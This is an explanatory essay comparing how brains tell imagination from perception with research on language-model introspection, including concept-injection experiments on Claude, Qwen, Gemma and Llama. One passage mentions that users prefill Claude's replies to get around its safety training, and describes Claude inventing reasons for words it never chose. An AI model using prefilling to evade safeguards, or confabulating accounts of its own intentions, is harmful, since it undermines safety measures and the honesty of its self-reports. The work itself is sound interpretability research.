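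This only works if suppressor bands block the senses and the muscles. Without the first band, the eyes would overwrite B with the real scene, A, and the next rule in the chain would have nothing to start from. The second band keeps Seer from picking up the first block before finding out that the last one would fall. Minsky described this scheme in his 1953 doctoral thesis, having heard that similar bands existed at the edges of some areas of the cortex. In 2005 he noted that they seemed to have vanished from recent texts, and suggested that brain researchers might find them again.

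Only the bands keep the machine from treating B as real, so Seer never has to check whether a description is imaginary. B looks like any other description, so if Seer stored it in memory and then lifted the bands, nothing in it would show that the arch had never been built. The bands also have to be selective. Minsky's fantasy about Challenger was useful only because it reached Anger, so whatever stopped him from shouting at Challenger can't have blocked every downstream process.

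William James's exercise with the imagined finger suggests a different way of stopping movement from the one in Seer, which uses a barrier. For James, the thought that the movement isn't real works more like a label.

### Acting out a dream

The sleeping brain has something much like Seer's bands. During REM sleep, when the most vivid dreams usually occur, the brain responds little to the senses, and signals from the brainstem keep most of the muscles from moving. In 1965, Michel Jouvet and François Delorme damaged the part of cats' brainstems that sends these signals. The cats then got up during REM sleep and seemed to stalk and attack prey that wasn't there.

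In 1986, Carlos Schenck and colleagues described a similar condition in people, now called *REM sleep behavior disorder*. People with the disorder, often older men, punch, kick or jump out of bed while asleep. If someone wakes them, they may describe a dream that fits the movements, such as fighting off an attacker.

REM sleep behavior disorder shows that internal activity can produce elaborate responses to something absent when the usual muscle paralysis of REM sleep fails. It doesn't show that high-level activity is enough, because dreams can also contain much sensory detail. The disorder also removes only the block on movement, not the one on sensory input, since the sleeper usually still doesn't notice the bedroom.

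A system can block an action without recognizing that its cause is imaginary. Healthy dreamers, for example, usually believe what they dream, but they don't get up and act on it.

### Perky's banana

In 1910, the psychologist Cheves Perky asked people to look at a screen and imagine something on it, such as a tomato, a leaf or a banana. Without telling them, she projected a faint picture of the same thing onto the screen and slowly brightened it until it should have been visible. Her participants took it for their own mental image. Some were surprised that their banana was upright when they had meant to imagine it lying down.

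This mistake, in which people take something real for something imagined, is called the *Perky effect*. It may occur partly because imagining makes people worse at seeing. In 1970, Sydney Segal and Vincent Fusella found that people became worse at detecting faint pictures while imagining pictures, and faint sounds while imagining sounds. But poor detection can't fully explain Perky's result. Her participants hadn't intended to imagine the banana upright, so the upright banana must have reached them through their eyes.

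The experiment is hard to repeat, because people who discover the projector will look for real pictures from then on. Nadine Dijkstra and Stephen Fleming dealt with this in 2023 by testing more than 400 people online, with only one critical trial each. Participants looked at visual noise, imagined diagonal lines in it, and rated how vivid the lines were. On the last trial, faint real lines slowly appeared, tilted either the way the person was imagining or the other way. The researchers then asked participants whether what they had seen was real or imagined.

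When the real lines matched what people were imagining, people were more likely to say that the lines were real. If Perky was right, they should have been more likely to dismiss them. People who called the lines real also tended to rate them as more vivid. The same was true in another experiment, where the last trial contained no lines.

### Adding the signals together

Dijkstra and Fleming conclude that the brain mixes imagined and sensory signals and judges the result by its strength. In a simple version, the total signal is

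s = p + i

where *p* is the strength of the signal from the eyes and *i* is the strength of the imagined one. A person judges the image to be real if *s* is above a threshold, *c*. Suppose that *c* is 1, a faint real pattern has a strength of 0.6, and an imagined one has a strength of 0.5. Neither would seem real by itself, but when they match, they add up to 1.1 and cross the threshold.

A brain that knew it was imagining could instead subtract its own contribution:

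s = p + i − î

where *î* is its estimate of *i*. If the estimate is right, imagining makes no difference, and the real pattern still counts as 0.6. If the estimate is too high, the brain subtracts part of the real picture as well. With a clearer picture of strength 1.2 and an estimate of 0.9, the total is only 0.8, and the person takes something real for imagination, as Perky's participants did.

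The 2023 results fit addition much better than full subtraction. They don't rule out partial subtraction, because matching imagery would still raise the total. The threshold account is also consistent with Perky's result if her pictures were too faint to cross the threshold, or if her participants, with no reason to suspect a projector, set it very high. The 2023 participants judged both vividness and reality themselves, so part of the link between the two could come from some people using a more generous standard for both.

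In 2025, Dijkstra, Fleming and colleagues looked for the total signal in the brain. They scanned 26 people who were searching for a faint pattern that was present on half of the trials, while imagining either the same pattern or a different one. Vivid imagery of the same pattern made people more likely to say they had seen it, even when it wasn't there. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a high-level visual area, predicted whether people would call the pattern real, regardless of whether they were right. Activity in the anterior insula, further forward in the brain, tracked their yes-or-no decision. This would fit with the insula applying the threshold to a signal from the fusiform gyrus, though scans can't show that it does.

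If this account is right, a simulus might be easy to recognize as imaginary because it leaves out the low-level detail. The sensory areas would be nearly inactive, so the total signal would stay below the threshold, but a process such as Anger could still respond to the high-level state. That would fit Minsky's experience quite well, since he was angry with Challenger without believing he had seen him. The more closely an imagined stimulus matches the real one at every level, the more likely the person imagining it is to mistake it for real.

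### Patterns and labels

The pattern of brain activity, as well as its strength, may help a system tell imagery from sight. Wadia's recordings and the scans by Saha Roy and colleagues both showed differences in pattern between the two. In 2024, Johanna Bergmann and colleagues reported that they could decode imagined content mainly from the deep layers of V1, and the content of an illusion, which looks real, mainly from the superficial layers.

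These studies show that the brain contains information about whether an image was seen or imagined, but a researcher's program might use differences that the brain ignores. They also don't directly contradict the threshold account, because a brain could have several clues and still rely mostly on signal strength when the task is to find faint stripes.

Another possibility is that the brain records that it produced the activity. When you move your eyes, the world seems to stay still even though its image sweeps across your retinas, but when you gently push the side of one eye with a finger, the world seems to jump. The usual explanation is that when the brain sends a command to the eye muscles, it also sends a copy, called a *corollary discharge*, to areas that process vision, which can then compensate for the movement. The brain sends no such copy when a finger moves the eye, so it attributes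 the movement to the world.

The brain may also label imagined speech as self-generated. In 2017, Thomas Whitford and colleagues asked people to say a syllable silently at the same moment they heard one. The brain's early response to the sound was smaller when the imagined and heard syllables matched. If the label is faulty, people could hear their own inner speech as someone else's, which might explain some hallucinated voices.

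Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed in 1981 that people use two kinds of clue to tell memories of real events from memories of imagined ones. Memories of real events tend to contain more sensory and spatial detail, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the effort of imagining. Someone who remembers struggling to picture a beach has a reason to doubt having been there, even if the picture is clear.

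The label account may apply to silent speech and the threshold account to visual imagery. Silent speech closely resembles speaking aloud, an action for which the brain already makes copies of its commands, while picturing stripes doesn't closely resemble any action. Judging that something looks real is also different from believing that it is real. Charles Lullin's hallucinations looked real enough to him, but he knew that they weren't.

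### Reporting an injected thought

A concept vector that researchers inject into a language model comes neither from the text nor from the model's normal processing, so noticing it is a little different from telling imagination from perception. Lindsey first tested whether models notice injected concepts, then ran experiments that are closer to reality monitoring.

In the first experiment, he told Claude that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Claude succeeded if it first said yes and only then named the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

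A model can also learn about its state by reading its own words, so it matters whether it reports an injected thought before or after writing the injected word. With "amphitheaters" injected in a late layer, Claude denied detecting anything, wrote the word in the middle of a sentence, remarked "wait, that's odd", and only then reported an injected thought. When Claude immediately says that it detects an injected thought, it can't have learned this from reading its own words.

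Claude might also say yes only because that lets it discuss the concept. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt so that Claude could discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and it still reported the injection in 9 of 50 trials. Random vectors had to be much stronger than concept vectors before Claude detected anything, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

### Keeping a thought apart from the text

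In another experiment, Lindsey gave Claude a sentence and injected an unrelated concept while the model processed it. He then asked Claude either to repeat the sentence or to say which word it was thinking about. To score the second task, a judge chose which of ten words best matched the answer, so a guess had a 10 percent chance of success. At moderate injection strengths, Opus 4.1 could often name the concept and also copy the sentence word for word. Every version of Claude he tested did well above chance at the two tasks combined.

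Lindsey suggests that different attention heads retrieve the words and the "thought", perhaps because the words are available in early layers and the concept only in later ones. The layer would then identify the source, much as cortical depth might in V1. But each question specified which kind of information to retrieve, so the experiment doesn't show that Claude would have distinguished the two without this help.

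Lindsey also asked Claude to write a sentence while thinking about something else, such as aquariums. The concept became active in the middle layers as Claude wrote. In older versions, it was still active in the final layer, where it could influence the next word. In Opus 4.1, it had returned to its normal level by then. This is a little like Seer's band between imagination and the muscles, though Opus 4.1 may have been more certain about what to write next, which would drown out the extra concept. When Lindsey told the models not to think about the concept, most of them still represented it slightly more than usual.

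### Taking credit for someone else's word

Users can write part of Claude's reply for it, and sometimes do so to get around its safety training. Claude therefore has a practical reason to distinguish its own words from those inserted by someone else. In Lindsey's experiment, described in the previous section, Claude usually called an inserted word such as "bread" an accident, but was more likely to accept it if Lindsey had injected the matching concept beforehand.

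Claude seems to have judged whether it meant to say the word by using a state it had computed before the reply, which served as a record of its intention. If it had only reread the conversation and worked out what it would have said, the injection should have made no difference, because the text was the same. Lindsey could falsify the record through the injection, and Claude then sometimes invented a reason why the word had come to mind.

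This is probably the closest of his experiments to human reality monitoring, because the model has to judge whether it produced something itself. It also indirectly tests whether an injected state can stand in for a stimulus, since Claude treated the state as if it were its own intention. The layer that worked best in the other two tests had little effect here, so Claude probably has several narrow ways of checking its internal states rather than one general monitor.

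### Hidden in the middle layers

A model might detect an injected concept without reporting it. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues tested this in *Latent Introspection* (2026), using a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. They injected a concept vector only while the model processed the first part of a conversation and removed it before asking about the injection, so the model could use only its stored record of the earlier text.

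With a plain prompt, the injection raised the probability that the model would answer yes only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. The researchers then added a passage explaining how a model could access its earlier states, along with the summary of Lindsey's paper. With this added text, the injection raised the probability of a yes to 39.9 percent. Without an injection, the added text raised false positives by only 0.6 percentage points, from 0.2 to 0.8 percent.

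The model's intermediate layers explain part of this difference. The researchers translated each layer's state into the word it favored and found a strong "yes" around layers 58 to 62 of 64, which faded in the last few layers. Training may have taught the model to deny having thoughts, although the study didn't test this.

They also asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected, and measured how much information its answers gave about the correct concept, in *bits*. If the nine concepts were equally likely, perfect answers would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits, roughly the same as narrowing nine options down to three. The model nearly always recognized "programming" but never recognized "cats" or "bread".

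Injecting random noise of the same size had almost no effect on how often the model answered yes, and injecting a concept had almost no effect on its answers to plain factual questions. But injection did change the answers to some confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. The wording of the prompt also mattered in ways that are hard to explain. A vague question about whether any concept seemed "particularly salient" worked best when the prompt also contained meaningless filler text. In a larger Llama model from Meta, the otherwise helpful passage about introspection lowered accuracy from 75 percent to 38.

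When the researchers falsely told Qwen that they had retrained it to favor a concept, it did about as well as when they described the injection truthfully. The model had information that something was different, and often about which concept was involved, but apparently none about what had been done to it.

### A default of "no"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces how Gemma3-27B detects injections. Some features in the later layers, called *gates*, make the model more likely to answer "no" and are most active when there is no injection. A very large number of other features, called *evidence carriers*, respond in the layers just after the injection. Each becomes more active as the model's state moves further in a particular direction, and together they suppress the gates, allowing the model to answer "yes".

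The researchers tested the gates by changing them directly. When they injected a concept but reset the gates to their normal values, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they copied the gates' low values from an injected run into a run without an injection, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25 percent of the time. So the model's report depends on an internal signal, and setting that signal artificially can produce a false report.

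Gemma couldn't detect injections before its final stages of training. The earlier version reported an injection about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one. In another family of models, the ability appeared after training that compared preferred replies with rejected ones, but not after training that only imitated good replies. The final training also seems to suppress reports of injections. Removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and its false positive rate from 0 to 7.3 percent.

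### Perhaps the input only looks odd

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also describes an objection from the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald. A model with "bread" injected into it may expect text about bread. A prompt about something else would then seem unlikely, and the model could infer from this unlikely input that something is wrong. Lederman and Mahowald found evidence that this kind of inference could explain some of the behavior, but not all of it.

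The revised version of the work, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), reports injecting 821 concepts into two very large open models. The models often detected an injection without identifying the concept. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 percent of the time. Stopping the injection before the model began its reply hardly affected how often it detected one, but made it much less likely to mention the right concept. This suggests that the models first detect a disturbance, and that the continuing injection later makes the right word more likely to appear in the answer.

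To test whether these reports were about the model's own state, Lederman and Mahowald asked it whether someone had injected a thought into another model. It had no evidence about the other model, but for injections in many of its layers, it answered yes almost as often as when asked about itself. For injections in some early layers, it answered yes much more often about itself, which the researchers at first took as a sign of direct access to its internal states. They later found that questions about itself also got few yes answers when the prompt was as long as the one about the other model. Prompt length could therefore explain the difference, and they lost confidence in their conclusion.

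One of their results counts against the simplest form of the objection. They replaced the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with an irrelevant word, such as "Bread". This made the text visibly strange, but the models never claimed to detect an injection when there was none.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) injected a concept into the model in some trials and in others told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with one. A model that can recognize interference with its internal activity should treat these cases differently, but Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought in both. The models still couldn't reliably tell the two apart when they were offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer. An irrelevant "Bread" in the text may fail to fool a model because it doesn't make the model's later state unusual enough, whereas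 an instruction to be obsessed with bread may.

The other studies don't answer this stronger objection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues showed that a trace of the injection survives, and the work on Gemma shows how such a disturbance can lead the model to answer yes, but an unusual prompt might suppress the same gates. Models can probably detect that their internal state is abnormal, but there's little evidence that they can tell why. Singh and colleagues don't claim that models lack introspection, and they think training could probably teach a model to separate the two cases. They couldn't test Lindsey's Claude models, so Claude might already do better.

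### What marks a state as one's own?

Singh and colleagues set a high standard for introspection. They point out that a simple program could report "my activations were altered" whenever its activity passed a certain level, and often be right, without representing anything about its own states. If Dijkstra and Fleming are correct, people may use a similar rule to decide whether an image is real. A system using such a rule can sort imagined from real fairly well without representing much about its own states, but it will make mistakes when an imagined signal is unusually strong or a real one unusually weak.

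A record of what the system intended to do could correct some of these mistakes, because the record doesn't depend on strength. Without it, people and Claude attribute output that is their own, or would otherwise seem to be, to something else. For example, a person who pushes on one eye sees the world move, and Claude says the word "bread" was an accident.

In 2009, Michel Desmurget, Angela Sirigu and colleagues also produced both kinds of error in people by stimulating patients' brains during surgery. When they stimulated the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, patients moved a limb but denied having moved. Stimulating the parietal cortex made patients want to move, and with a stronger current they believed they had moved, although their muscles showed no activity. Their intention to move led them to claim a movement that never happened, much as Claude accepted a word it had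 never chosen.
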